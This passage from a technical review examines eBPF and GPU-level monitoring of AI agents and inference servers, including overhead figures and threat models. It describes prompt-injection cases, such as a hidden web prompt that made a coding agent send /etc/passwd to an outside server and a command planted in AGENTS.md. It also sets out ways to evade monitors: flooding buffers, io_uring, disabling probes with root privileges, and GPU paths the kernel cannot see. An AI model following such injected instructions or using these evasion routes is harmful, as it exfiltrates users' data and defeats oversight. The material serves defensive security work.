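| 14.0 s: a build that the agent started earlier opens `util.c` | Yes | No | No |

The first event clearly belongs to the reply, and AgentSight would discard the second. The third is harder because it falls within the agent's process tree but can't be matched to a particular reply. Such events must be common, since a reply with the command `python build.py` doesn't list the files the script will open. If the agent asks its user to approve a command, the wait will usually exceed half a second, leaving only ancestry and matching arguments to link the command to the reply.

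In the second stage, AgentSight gives the combined log to another language model prompted to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation of any suspicious activity and a confidence score. This lets AgentSight report attacks that no rule describes. However, the log also contains any text the attacker wrote for the agent, which might mislead the analyst model too.

### What the AgentSight case studies establish

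In the first case study, a coding agent had to download and build a C project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it read `/etc/passwd` and send the file to an outside server, supposedly as a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The analyst model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated task.

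The other two cases concern efficiency. In one, an agent repeated a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the analyst model traced the loop to an error the agent never corrected. In the other, the trace of six coding agents contained 3,153 events after merging and showed some agents waiting for files that others had locked.

The first case shows that AgentSight can trace an attack from a web page, through a model's reply, to a file read and an upload. System calls alone would have revealed both, and a rule on outgoing connections could have stopped the theft, but neither would have identified the web page responsible. One detected attack is little evidence of how many others AgentSight would detect. Zheng and colleagues report no harmless runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

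eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the project's current guide, states that the tool now finds built-in encryption libraries automatically for several agents. It still cannot use eBPF to read the conversations of Cursor, an AI code editor, whose encryption code is in a stripped component and whose messages are not in the format that AgentSight expects. For Cursor it reads the editor's own session files, which a compromised editor could alter.

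### Following a cause through a file

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, object that AgentSight loses track of an attack whose steps are linked only by a file. In their example, an agent writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler, cron, starts the script long after the agent has finished. The resulting shell does not descend from the agent, and the delay far exceeds 500 milliseconds.

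AgentLoupe assigns a number to each new prompt and attaches it to the thread that sent the prompt. Child processes inherit the number, as with ModelShield's labels. When a numbered process writes a file, AgentLoupe also stores the number in a BPF map under the file's identifier, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits the number. A process can also inherit the number through a connection. In a test, AgentLoupe traced the scheduled shell and its network connection back to the request that had produced the script. In a second test, one session planted a command in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and AgentLoupe linked the command to the later session that followed it.

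If a numbered process writes to a file that many programs read, its number can spread to all of them, and they may all appear connected to one prompt. AgentLoupe limits this spread by starting a new number at each new prompt and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how many links are wrong or missing. They also leave a direct comparison with AgentSight on such attacks to future work, so the evidence for AgentLoupe's advantage is its design and two demonstrations.

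The same method could in principle connect the requests in the Ollama leak. The uploaded file's number would pass to the model made from it, then to the connection that sends the model out. But Ollama serves all its users from one process, and Go can move work between threads, so a number attached to a thread could end up on a different user's request.

### Probes inside an inference engine

In ProfInfer, Zou and colleagues trace llama.cpp at three levels: the generation of each token, each group of operations assigned to one processor, and each individual operation. They place a probe at the start and end of each function to measure how long it runs. They can read an operation's name, such as `ffn_out-0`, by following pointers from the function's arguments. For models that use only a few of their "expert" subnetworks for each token, they can also read which ones the model used. ProfInfer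 can switch off some probes if the model becomes too slow.

For security, two probes on `llama_decode` could mark the inference phase:

```
at entry to llama_decode:
    phase[current thread] = INFERENCE

at return from llama_decode:
    delete phase[current thread]
```

An `execve` on a thread with this mark would mean the server is starting a program during a calculation. The mark would do for a compiled server what ModelShield's wrappers do for Python. The monitor would miss calls from llama.cpp's worker threads unless it marked those threads too. Nobody appears to have tested the idea against an attack.

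### eACGM's model of normal performance

eACGM combines timings from several layers. Its uprobes cover CUDA's memory allocation and launch functions, `PyObject_CallFunction` in the Python interpreter, the functions behind PyTorch's operations, and NCCL calls such as `ncclAllReduce`, which combines results from many GPUs. It looks for CUDA in both PyTorch's own files and the system's library folders. The compiler had obscured the names of PyTorch's functions, so the team located them by reverse engineering. A separate NVIDIA library supplies each process's GPU memory use and load, along with the GPU's power and temperature.

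eACGM then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes normal behaviour as several clusters of measurements. This suits software with more than one normal state, such as a training job that alternates between short and long messages. The density is

```
p(x) = π₁ N(x | μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, C_K)

N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) = exp( −½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ) ) / √( (2π)ᵈ |Cₖ| )
```

Here x is the list of d measurements for one event, and K is the number of clusters. Each cluster k has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ, and a covariance matrix Cₖ, which describes how widely the measurements spread and how they vary together. Training starts from random values, estimates how likely each event is to belong to each cluster, and recalculates the clusters from those estimates. It repeats these last two steps until the clusters stabilise. Xu and colleagues suggest training on recent data, such as the past hour.

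For each new event, eACGM finds the cluster that gives the highest density and compares that density with a threshold δ:

```
x is anomalous if the largest N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) is below δ
```

In an invented example, the only measurement is the duration of an `ncclAllReduce` call. Short messages take 2 ms on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 ms, long ones take 10 ms with a standard deviation of 1 ms, and δ is 0.01.

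| Duration | Density, short messages | Density, long messages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 ms | 0.58 | Practically 0 | Normal |
| 6 ms | Practically 0 | 0.00013 | Anomalous |
| 11 ms | Practically 0 | 0.24 | Normal |

If short and long messages are equally common, 6 ms is the overall average, so a rule based on distance from the average would not flag it. The mixture model flags it because neither kind of message normally takes about 6 ms.

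The fixed threshold can flag every call in a widely spread cluster, because such a cluster has a low density even at its centre. For example, if a third kind of call had a standard deviation of 50 ms, its highest density would be 0.008, and eACGM would flag every such call. Measuring how many standard deviations an event lies from its nearest cluster would avoid this.

### How well eACGM found faults

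Xu and colleagues tested eACGM while training GPT-2 on two machines with six GPUs each. They slowed some PyTorch operations, simulated GPU timeouts and memory errors, made several processes share a GPU, and added network delays and packet loss. The dataset had more than a million samples, with about five normal ones for every anomalous one.

| Layer | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA timing | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
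| Python timing | 76.3% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| PyTorch timing | 76.5% | 78.2% | 72.6% |
| GPU hardware | 65.1% | 59.5% | 58.7% |
| NCCL communication | 85.0% | 80.1% | 80.8% |

The mixture model beat all six alternatives the team tried, including three that learn from labelled examples. But with five normal samples for every fault, a detector that labelled every sample normal would be right about 83% of the time, and only the NCCL result is better. Comparison with this baseline may be unfair to eACGM, because the three published scores imply that between 39% and 53% of the samples in each layer were faults. Perhaps the team scored a more balanced selection.

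False alarms are a problem under either interpretation. For CUDA timing, accuracy and recall are both about 74%, so eACGM must also have classified about 74% of the normal samples correctly. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,600 of every 10,000 normal events.

### What a compromise detector would have to show

All the faults in this test were slowdowns, errors or competition for resources. eACGM would have to detect real attacks in a model-hosting process before it could count as a compromise detector. It would most likely detect secret cryptocurrency mining, which uses the GPU heavily and should change its load, power and temperature. Reading a private key, by contrast, takes well under a millisecond and changes none of eACGM's GPU or communication measurements. Adding file paths and network addresses would help, but a test would then have to show that eACGM's timings catch something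 that system calls alone miss.

The detector would also have to distinguish attacks from ordinary performance problems, or its users would soon stop trusting it. In six months at Alibaba, SysOM-AI helped engineers diagnose 94 confirmed performance problems, according to Zheng and colleagues. The causes included overheating GPUs, network interrupts and excessive logging.

Inference is probably harder to model than a repetitive training job, because users influence the timings. In ProfInfer's measurements, each token took longer as the conversation grew, and mixture-of-experts models slowed down when a required expert was no longer in memory. A long conversation on an unusual subject might therefore look anomalous. A convincing test would include months of such harmless variation and report false alarms per day.

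Retraining on the past hour has the same weakness as a profile that updates itself, because a mining program would pass as normal after running steadily for an hour. A defender would need to keep an older, trusted model for comparison.

### Limiting what a monitor stores

The recording of Claude Code contained full conversations, the system prompt and the token that authorised the agent's requests. Anyone who copied it could read the conversations and perhaps use the account until the token expired. On an inference server, a similar recording would contain every user's prompts, which are among the data the Ollama attack steals from memory.

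AgentSight's `record` command saves each session as a database in the current directory, which for a coding agent is often a project folder that other people can read. eunomia-bpf warns users to treat these files as sensitive. AgentSight and AgentLoupe also pass their traces to another language model, so the text leaves the machine a second time if an outside company runs that model.

The surest protection is to record no text. The rules in RE-MOAT, ModelShield and vigil need only paths, addresses and program names, and ProfInfer's probes return names, sizes and timings. SysOM-AI stores even less for its CPU profiles. It counts identical call stacks in a BPF map and collects the totals every five seconds, which reduces the data by a factor of 10 to 50. Even without prompts, file names and command lines can reveal private information, so these records also need access controls.

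When a rule needs text, the monitor can examine it and keep only part of it. Gopalakrishna's system copies up to 16 KiB of each write for inspection. Its lasting record of a connection includes a summary of the first bytes, such as the host, path, length and a hash (a short code computed from the content). An investigator can check a suspicious request against the hash but cannot recover an unknown request from it. An attacker can also use the hash to confirm a guess at a short, predictable prompt, so a hash that also depends on a secret key is safer.

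A monitor could also remove authorisation headers before writing to disk, or keep recent text in memory and save it only when a system-call rule raises an alarm. The second approach would preserve the text that explains an immediate attack. It would lose the prompt behind Bao and colleagues' scheduled script, which runs an hour later, unless the monitor kept every prompt for at least that long.

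## What monitoring costs in time and processor load

Tracing takes processor time away from the server. An administrator can make a rough estimate from two numbers:

```
share of one processor core = traced calls per second × added time per call
```

Suppose a busy inference server makes 50,000 system calls per second and tracing adds 500 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to each. The monitor would use 0.025 seconds of processor time every second, or 2.5% of one core. Tracing 200,000 library calls per second at 1 microsecond each would take 20% of one core. On a 16-core machine that is only 1.25% of the total capacity, but it could still slow the server badly if one thread makes most of the calls and the others have to wait for it.

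The delay to a single request depends on how many traced calls it causes. If a request causes 200 traced calls in sequence and tracing adds 500 nanoseconds to each, the user waits an extra 0.1 milliseconds.

Both estimates leave out the monitoring program's work of reading, interpreting and storing the records. Only one system has figures for both the probes alone and the full monitoring setup, and there this extra work made the total slowdown several times larger than the slowdown from the probes.

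### Why loading costs more than inference

Digregorio and colleagues timed RE-MOAT on a laptop, running the frameworks on its CPU rather than a GPU. Tracing added 0.001 to 3.224 seconds, depending on the framework and phase. Preparing the framework before tracing began took another 0.126 to 2.273 seconds.

The time that monitoring added to inference depended little on model size. A larger model needs more arithmetic, but matrix operations make no system calls, so there is nothing extra to trace. Loading a larger model does take more calls because the file is bigger. A framework that reads a 4 GB file in 1 MB pieces makes about 4,000 `read` calls, while one that maps the file into memory avoids most of them. Digregorio and colleagues found that the time added to loading grew roughly in proportion to model size, although it became a smaller share of the total loading time.

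The timings are for ptrace, which halts the process at every call. RE-MOAT also runs a Python function each time. An eBPF monitor should be much faster. If it added 500 nanoseconds per call, 10,000 calls would add 5 milliseconds to a load. Digregorio and colleagues did not time the same loads with eBPF, so the actual saving is unknown.

### What one probe costs

Uprobes are among the slower probes because each breakpoint interrupts the program and the kernel must also run the instruction that the breakpoint replaced. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer, 2026) reports that a lighter probe it introduces took 394 nanoseconds and that uprobes took 25% longer, or about 490 nanoseconds. Timing a function requires two probes, one at its start and one at its end, so a realistic estimate is 1 microsecond per library call.

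One probe for code inside an Intel SGX enclave, a region of memory that the processor hides from the operating system, took about 2.8 microseconds per call. Tracing 200,000 calls per second with it would use 56% of a core.

*Enabling Heterogeneous Performance Analysis for Scientific Workloads* (2025) reports that uprobes slowed a test program by 4.8%, but the program ran for only about a millisecond, so the added time was 0.05 milliseconds. If most of that delay was fixed, rather than growing with the program's running time, it would be negligible for a server that runs for weeks.

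Tracepoints and LSM hooks avoid the breakpoint, since the process is already in the kernel when it reaches them. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compared them on a 24-core machine running Linux 6.1, along with kprobes, which attach to a kernel function using a breakpoint, and fentry, which calls the eBPF program directly from the start of the function. The three workloads opened 50,000 web connections, wrote 50,000 files of 512 KB, and ran the small program `echo` 50,000 times. The figures are increases in processor time over the same workload without tracing, averaged over ten runs.

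| Where the eBPF program ran | Web connections | File creation | Process creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint at system-call entry | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| Kprobe at system-call entry | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| fentry at system-call entry | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| LSM hook | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| Kprobe on the function that calls the LSM hook | 1.10% | 8.99% | 1.10% |
| fentry on the function that calls the LSM hook | 0.82% | 7.01% | 1.04% |

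The workload affected overhead much more than the type of probe did. Switching from the probe with the highest overhead to the one with the lowest reduced overhead by about two percentage points on file creation and less than one on the other workloads. These figures leave out an advantage of the LSM hook. Houssel and colleagues registered their program after all other security modules, so it ran only for operations that those modules had allowed. The other types need a second program at the exit to discard refused operations, which adds to their overhead.

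Each test recorded only one kind of event, and none of the workloads resembles an inference server. A monitor that follows files, connections and processes together would incur the overhead of all three.

The number of probes can affect processor load more than the time each one takes. *Waiting at the front door* (2026) compares tools that trace network packets through the kernel. One of them, pwru, added more than 25% to processor load when it probed every function that handles a packet, with its eBPF programs taking about 520 nanoseconds per run. Its overhead was 1.5% when it probed only the functions needed to measure delays.

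### Overheads measured on AI systems

The published results for four systems measure quite different things:

| System | Hardware | Workload | Baseline | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Server with Linux 6.14; processor not stated | Claude Code exploring a repository, writing code and compiling | The same tasks without tracing, three runs each | 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% more time |
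| eACGM | Two machines, each with six NVIDIA A40 GPUs | Training GPT-2 | None reported | Described as low, with no figure |
| ProfInfer | Orange Pi single-board computers | Generating text with llama.cpp on the processor | Generation without tracing | 1.7% to 4.0% fewer tokens per second |
| Argus | Virtual machine with two processor cores | An agent running shell commands | None for speed | 21.2 milliseconds to attach; no time per call |

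AgentSight's average overhead of 2.9% can't be compared with ProfInfer's results, although the figures are similar. Zheng and colleagues timed whole tasks by an agent whose language model ran elsewhere, so the agent spent much of each task waiting for replies. The agent may also take different steps on each run. In the coding task, the difference was 1.1 seconds on a baseline of 22.5 seconds, which could easily be chance with only three runs. Their result suggests that tracing an agent adds little overhead, but it doesn't show how tracing would affect the server that runs the model.

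ProfInfer's measurements are the closest to those of an inference server. Zou and colleagues found that the probes took at most 0.7% of each core's time, yet text generation slowed by up to 4.0%. They attribute part of the slowdown to passing and logging the records, which competes for memory that text generation depends on heavily. Across their tests, the slowdown was four to six times the probes' share of processor time, so an estimate based only on that share would have been far too low. Prompt processing did not slow down. When ProfInfer traced only tokens and groups of operations, generation slowed by 0.1%, which suggests that marking the inference phase with probes on `llama_decode` would slow generation very little.

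Tracing every operation could take up a larger share of processor time on faster hardware, because more operations run each second. In a hypothetical example, generating a token takes 500 operations, four threads work on each, and each thread triggers a probe when it starts and finishes, for a total of 4,000 probe runs per token. If each run takes 500 nanoseconds, the probes use 2% of a core at 10 tokens per second and 20% at 100. A GPU server would need different probes, so results from a small board don't reliably predict its overhead.

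Argus's attach time is a one-off overhead. Kashyap and colleagues do not report how long a connection waits for a verdict. On some calls, that wait includes the time a second language model takes to answer. The delay is probably minor for an agent that already waits seconds for its own model.

Xu and colleagues describe eACGM as having low overhead but publish no measurement of it. One of its probes runs on Python function calls, and a busy program can make many of them, so the claim needs a test.

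### How long a scan takes

ModelShield's scan times include loading and running the model, so they don't measure the overhead of tracing alone. Ali and Case report a median scan time of 12.34 seconds, excluding downloads, with 90% of scans finished within 35.47 seconds and the longest taking 298.86 seconds. Almost all of that time is spent running the model under observation; matching the calls against the patterns takes a median of 0.16 seconds. To measure the tracing overhead, Ali and Case would have to run the same models in the same environment with tracing switched off.

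DynaHug's median was 3.54 seconds on the same machines. But DynaHug loads only PyTorch models and never runs inference, so this doesn't mean strace is faster than eBPF.

For someone who scans models before deployment, the total time matters more than the overhead. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day, so the 105,000 models from Hugging Face would take about 22 days. A company that adopts a few models a week would hardly notice the wait.

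### What happens when the event buffer fills

A monitor with low overhead can still miss events, because the kernel discards new records when the event buffer is full. Suppose an 8 MB buffer holds about 33,000 records of 256 bytes each. If a server produces 200,000 records per second and the monitoring program can handle 150,000, the buffer fills in about two-thirds of a second. After that, the monitor loses a quarter of all records. A larger buffer would help with a short burst, but would only delay the loss if the server kept producing records at this rate.

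The monitor is most likely to lose events when many calls arrive at once, as they do while a model loads, which is also when a malicious pickle file runs its payload. An attacker could increase the losses by adding thousands of harmless calls to hide a few harmful ones.

ModelShield empties its buffer continuously and records new threads and processes in a separate buffer. A live monitor could similarly record program starts and outgoing connections in a separate buffer, so that a burst of file reads would not displace them.

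The administrator also needs to know when records are missing. The older perf buffer reports losses, but in ProfInfer's tests it slowed generation by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points more than the ring buffer did with the same settings. A monitor can use the faster ring buffer and still detect losses if it counts its failed attempts to reserve space in the buffer.

Argus counts lost records and denies any connection or risky file change that it can't record. This stops an attacker from getting a harmful operation past the monitor by flooding the buffer. On an inference server, however, a burst of harmless activity could also cause Argus to refuse connections. An administrator would have to decide whether an unrecorded connection or an interrupted service is worse.

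Houssel and colleagues examined eight systems that trace how files, processes and connections affect one another, along with five recording tools that could supply their data. They concluded that most of them cannot guarantee that records are complete and unaltered.

### Filtering, counting and sampling

*Hybrid Runtime Detection of Malicious Containers Using eBPF* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Tetragon rather than Falco because Tetragon discards irrelevant events inside the kernel, whereas Falco applies its rules after events have left the kernel. The experiments measured classification accuracy, not the load either tool added, so the expected saving is inferred from the tools' designs. Testing both on the server in question, with equivalent rules, would show which adds less load.

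Filtering itself takes a little processor time, because even a quick check of the process ID, like the one Argus makes first, has to run for every process that reaches the same hook. Argus also drops file events under routine paths, such as system libraries and Python's caches. That removes a lot of noise, but such a filter could also hide a server reading a library that an attacker has replaced.

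Counting events in the kernel also reduces the number of records. The tool introduced in *Waiting at the front door* keeps its measurements as running totals. The monitoring program collects these periodically, so its work doesn't grow with the traffic. DynaHug's classifier could work from such totals, but RE-MOAT and ModelShield couldn't, because their rules depend on file names and addresses.

Sampling, or recording only a fraction of calls, works for diagnosing performance problems because a slow operation usually recurs thousands of times, but it is poor at detecting attacks because a theft may need each call only once. A monitor that records a random 10% of calls has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recording all four steps when a process opens a key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends the data.

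A better way to reduce the load is to record every call of the rare, informative types and leave out the common ones. If a server makes 200 `execve` and `connect` calls per second, tracing them at 1 microsecond each uses only 0.02% of a core. Leaving out `read` and `write` would save much more processor time, but ModelShield could then no longer compare the number of bytes read from a file with the number sent.

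ProfInfer can switch off probes when generation falls below a target such as 5 tokens per second. This is sensible for a performance tool but risky for a security monitor, because an attacker could slow the server with long prompts and then act while the probes are off. A monitor that must reduce its load should stop recording timings first and keep recording new programs and connections.

### What a fair test would report

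A convincing test would run a real inference server with the same model, hardware and sequence of requests under four conditions: without a monitor, with probes that discard their records in the kernel, with full recording, and with blocking rules switched on. Comparing the results would separate the overhead of the probes from that of handling records and enforcing rules.

The test should also vary the load. On a half-idle server, the monitoring program can run on spare cores and appear to slow nothing down. Near full capacity, it takes processor time and memory that the model-hosting process needs. The test should include loading a second model while the first is answering requests, since that causes a burst of system calls while users are waiting.

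Average response time can hide serious delays. Suppose every request takes 200 milliseconds without a monitor, and the monitor delays 2% of them by 400 milliseconds. The average rises by only 8 milliseconds, or 4%. But the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, triples to 600 milliseconds.

| Measurement | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Tokens and requests per second at full load | Shows how much capacity the monitor takes |
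| Median, 99th-percentile and slowest response times | Shows whether a few users wait much longer |
| Time to load each model | Covers the phase with the most system calls |
| Processor time and memory for the whole machine | Includes the monitoring program as well as the probes |
| Traced calls per second, by type | Lets others estimate the cost on their own servers |
| Dropped events, by type | Shows whether low overhead came at the price of missing records |
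| Connections delayed or refused by mistake | Covers the extra cost of blocking |

Counting dropped events isn't enough, because a filter may have removed the wrong ones before they reached the buffer. During the busiest part of the test, the server could start a harmless program that reads a decoy key and connects to a test address. Repeating this 1,000 times and reporting how often the monitor recorded both actions would show whether it still works under heavy load.

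## What the monitor cannot see, and how it is protected

A monitor can miss a compromise even if it loses no records. The attacker may need only calls the server normally makes, or the harm may happen on the GPU, which makes no system calls. An attacker with enough privilege can also switch the monitor off or falsify its records.

### Harm without an unusual call

An attacker who alters a model's weights can change its predictions without changing the calls its server makes. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), part of a draft security framework, excludes attacks on a program's data because they trigger no eBPF or kernel signal.

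The remedy is to check the weights themselves. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), the main document of the same framework, recommends that the operator store the weights using authenticated encryption, so that decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. Hashing the file at start-up would also work, but some weight files exceed 100 GB and would cause a long delay. Authenticated encryption does not detect later changes in memory, or poisoning that occurred before the model was encrypted. A signature from the model's publisher helps guard against such earlier poisoning if the publisher is honest. Spina and colleagues also recommend hashing the files that hold system prompts and filter rules, which are small enough to hash quickly.

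A customer can copy much of a model's behaviour by sending it many ordinary queries and training another model on the answers. These queries are indistinguishable from any others at the kernel level. The evidence is in the application's log, which records the number and content of each account's requests, so per-account limits also belong in the application.

Rules on outgoing connections check where data goes but not what it contains. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their eBPF rules cannot detect data hidden in permitted connections, including in DNS queries, which look up the addresses of domain names. They suggest recording the names a server looks up and comparing them with a list of allowed domains. They also propose a signed list of the databases from which a model may fetch documents. eBPF programs would block or report connections to any other database. An attacker could still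 misuse a database on the list, so each one needs its own access controls.

### How a GPU job starts without a system call

Edera's *GPU Runtime Security*, an article by a company that sells isolation software, describes the kernel as seeing a single `ioctl` call when a program starts a GPU job. On NVIDIA hardware the kernel usually sees even less. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, describe four steps:

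1. NVIDIA's driver library, which runs inside the process, translates a CUDA call into hardware commands and writes them to a buffer.
2. It adds the buffer's address and length to a queue.
3. It writes the queue's number to a "doorbell", a GPU register that the kernel driver has already mapped into the process's memory.
4. The GPU fetches the commands and carries them out.

None of these steps enters the kernel. The process makes system calls earlier, for example to map the doorbell. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's protected computing mode, similarly found that the library interacts with the kernel driver mainly to set up its command channels and clean up memory. A record of `ioctl` calls therefore shows that a process is preparing to use the GPU, but not how many jobs it runs or what they compute.

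Yan and colleagues recovered the missing commands by modifying NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver. They set a hardware watchpoint on the doorbell, which made the processor interrupt the process at each write so the kernel could copy the new commands. Reading the doorbell always returned zero, so they redirected the process's writes to an ordinary page of memory and forwarded each value to the GPU. They built this to study performance. A defender who adopted it would have to maintain a custom driver and interrupt the server every time it submitted work.

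Data can also move without the kernel's involvement. Edera points out that GPUs read and write main memory directly, and that GPUs in the same machine exchange data over their own links. *SigmaTrace* (2026) describes GPU programs that instruct a network card to write into the memory of remote machines, sometimes hundreds of times in one run. Tools that trace communication code on the host miss these transfers, as would a rule at `socket_connect`, and NVIDIA's profiler reports only totals for the card. The network transfers require a special device, which an administrator can leave out of the server's container if the model runs on a single machine.

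### Tracing inside the GPU

Researchers have begun to put monitoring code on the GPU itself, but a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and recording each one would overload its memory. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. The threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together, so a tracer can often make one record for the whole warp.

*gpu_ext* (2025) uses this to run eBPF programs on the GPU. In a test with llama.cpp processing prompts, its tools added 3% to 14% overhead, compared with 85% to 87% for NVBit, an older tool that inserts code into GPU programs. It keeps frequently used data in GPU memory because reaching a map on the CPU side took about 6,000 times as long. The tools in this test measured when groups of threads finished, how evenly they shared the work and how long jobs took to start. These measurements are useful for tuning but are not evidence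 that the tools can detect an attack.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) does address attacks. Before a program runs, the system maps the permitted jumps between blocks of its CPU and GPU code. During the run, it records each warp's path and checks it against the map. It also checks which GPU program the CPU started, from where in the CPU's code, and with how many threads.

They illustrate the need for this second check with a robot that carries several models. If an attacker makes it run another legitimate model instead of its obstacle detector, the robot may report a clear path when there is none. The substitute follows its own map perfectly, so only the link to the CPU reveals the switch.

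WarpGuard detected a published attack that exploits a memory error in GPU code. Lindenmeier and colleagues tested it on a small computer for robots and describe its overhead as moderate, including on eight inference workloads. It relies on NVBit, so anyone deploying it on a busy server would need to measure the slowdown there. It also trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA, and does not cover code that an attacker injects into GPU memory. WarpGuard would probably miss altered weights, because the same GPU programs run whatever the weights are.

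A third approach infers what the GPU is doing from side-channel signals, which are indirect traces of its activity. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares these signals with recordings of trusted GPU programs. It detected four types of attack with few false alarms, and its best detection rate was 100%. That best case does not show how reliable the method would be on a server whose users keep changing its workload.

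### Behaviour that a test run does not trigger

Some malicious models trigger only on a particular input, package or date, so a clean test result applies only to the conditions the tester created. Testers can make the test more realistic by installing the same packages as the live server and replaying a sample of its real requests. They should also test every phase in which they will use the model. Digregorio and colleagues include training in their threat model, but RE-MOAT has no allowlist for it, so a company that fine-tunes downloaded models would have to build one.

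No test can wait for every possible trigger, so monitoring has to continue after deployment.

### Closing gaps in kernel coverage

Linux's io_uring interface lets a process submit file and network operations without an ordinary system call for each, so a monitor that traces only those calls may have an incomplete record. Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/kernel/* describes a setting, `io_uring_disabled`, that restricts it:

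| Value | Who can create a new io_uring instance |
|---|---|
| 0 (default) | Any process |
| 1 | Privileged processes and members of a group that the administrator chooses |
| 2 | No process |

Existing io_uring instances keep working under all three values of `kernel.io_uring_disabled`, so the administrator should set the value before starting the model server, or restart the server afterwards. If the serving software needs io_uring, value 1 can limit it to that service. The monitor should then attach its rules to LSM hooks, because the kernel makes the same security checks for file opens and connections through io_uring as it does for those through ordinary system calls.

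The arguments that a monitor reads at the start of a call may also differ from those the kernel finally uses. *Tracee's Security Model*, from Aqua Security, recommends recording both the start of `execve` and the later LSM check, `security_bprm_check`. If the first record names `/bin/ls` and the second `/bin/bash`, someone may have tampered with the call, and the LSM record alone would not show the mismatch. The comparison has to allow for symbolic links, or an ordinary alias such as `python` for `python3` could raise a false alarm.

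A process's recorded identity can also be out of date. According to Tetragon's *Threat Model*, the tool records the user ID and privileges when a process starts, and only for its main thread. A process that later gains privileges may still appear unprivileged in the log. Tracing the calls that change a user ID or privileges captures these later changes.

Software upgrades can also reduce coverage. A new kernel can add a system call that is missing from the list of traced calls, and a library upgrade can break a uprobe. After each upgrade, the administrator should review the list and test every probe.

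### Published threat models for eBPF

A monitor that runs in the kernel needs high privilege, which makes it both a target and a risk. Brown (2024), in *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF*, describes two reports on these dangers that the eBPF Foundation paid outside firms to write and published in November 2024. ControlPlane produced a threat model with guidance for organisations that deploy eBPF, and NCC Group audited the verifier's code.

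The two reports address different risks. One is that a flaw in the verifier could let a malicious eBPF program take over the kernel. The other is that a mistake in deployment could let the wrong person load a program that the verifier correctly accepts. The verifier checks only that a program will not damage the kernel, so it can accept a malicious program that leaves certain events out of a log.

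Developers of individual tools have published more specific threat models. Aqua Security's threat model for Tracee distinguishes an attacker who has root, Linux's administrator account, from one who controls the kernel. While Tracee's eBPF programs are attached, even a root process cannot bypass them with ordinary system calls. But a root process can switch Tracee off if it has `CAP_BPF` or `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, two of the permissions into which Linux divides root's power.

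This distinction matters for a server like Triton, where a successful attack can give the attacker root. Containers normally withhold both permissions, so root inside a container is much weaker than root on the host. Tetragon's developers conclude that an attacker confined to an ordinary container cannot alter Tetragon's programs or settings, but can flood it with events. Tetragon can limit the events from each container and reports when a limit takes effect. That report should trigger a separate alert, since the attacker may be trying to hide activity among the dropped events.

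Aqua Security offers only "best-effort detection" of an attacker in the kernel. Its tool, Tracee, relies on the kernel being sound when Tracee starts. It may detect a rootkit (software that hides an intruder by altering the system) that arrives later, but it cannot reliably find one that is already there. Aqua Security therefore advises starting Tracee early in the boot process and checking the kernel with a separate tool. Tetragon's developers say that nobody should trust any security data from a host where an attacker has full root access, because the attacker can insert false events as well as remove true ones.

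### Restricting who can change the monitor

Ordinary users rarely need to load eBPF programs. Setting `unprivileged_bpf_disabled` to 1 blocks them from doing so until the next reboot, while 2 blocks them but lets an administrator change the setting back. Neither value stops a process that holds `CAP_BPF` or `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, so a model server should have neither.

The Linux kernel documentation describes two further settings that make it harder for an attacker with root to change the kernel. Setting `modules_disabled` to 1 stops anyone from loading or unloading kernel modules, and setting `kexec_load_disabled` to 1 stops anyone from loading a replacement kernel. Nobody can undo either setting without a reboot. On a GPU server, the administrator has to wait until the GPU driver's modules have loaded before setting `modules_disabled`.

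The US National Security Agency's SeaBee project tries to protect a monitor even from an attacker with root access. NSA's *Threat Model* lists the actions SeaBee aims to prevent, including killing the monitoring process, controlling it through ptrace, changing its BPF maps and deleting its stored eBPF programs. It also covers control over which kernel modules may load, since a malicious module could undo the other protections. Such a system has to be in place before the attacker gains root.

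The monitor's files and controls need protection too. Anyone who can read its log can learn which actions it records, and anyone who can use its control socket may be able to change its rules. Tetragon allows only its own user and group to access the socket, so a model server must not run under either. In a Kubernetes cluster, one account with permission to edit policies could weaken monitoring on every machine. Tetragon's developers suggest requiring more than one person to approve changes to critical policies.

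These measures do not detect changes to a program after it loads. Fuhriman (2026) points out in *MITRE's New Framework* that the verifier checks a program once, and that a signature on its file does not detect later changes in memory. He reports exercises in which a program that should have logged system calls had been silently disabled. His company, Invary, sells software that looks for such changes, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his point about the verifier is correct.

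### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

MITRE (2026), the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, released a draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* on 16 July 2026 and invited comments until 31 August. The University of Kansas and two companies, Invary and Fr0ntierX, collaborated on the draft.

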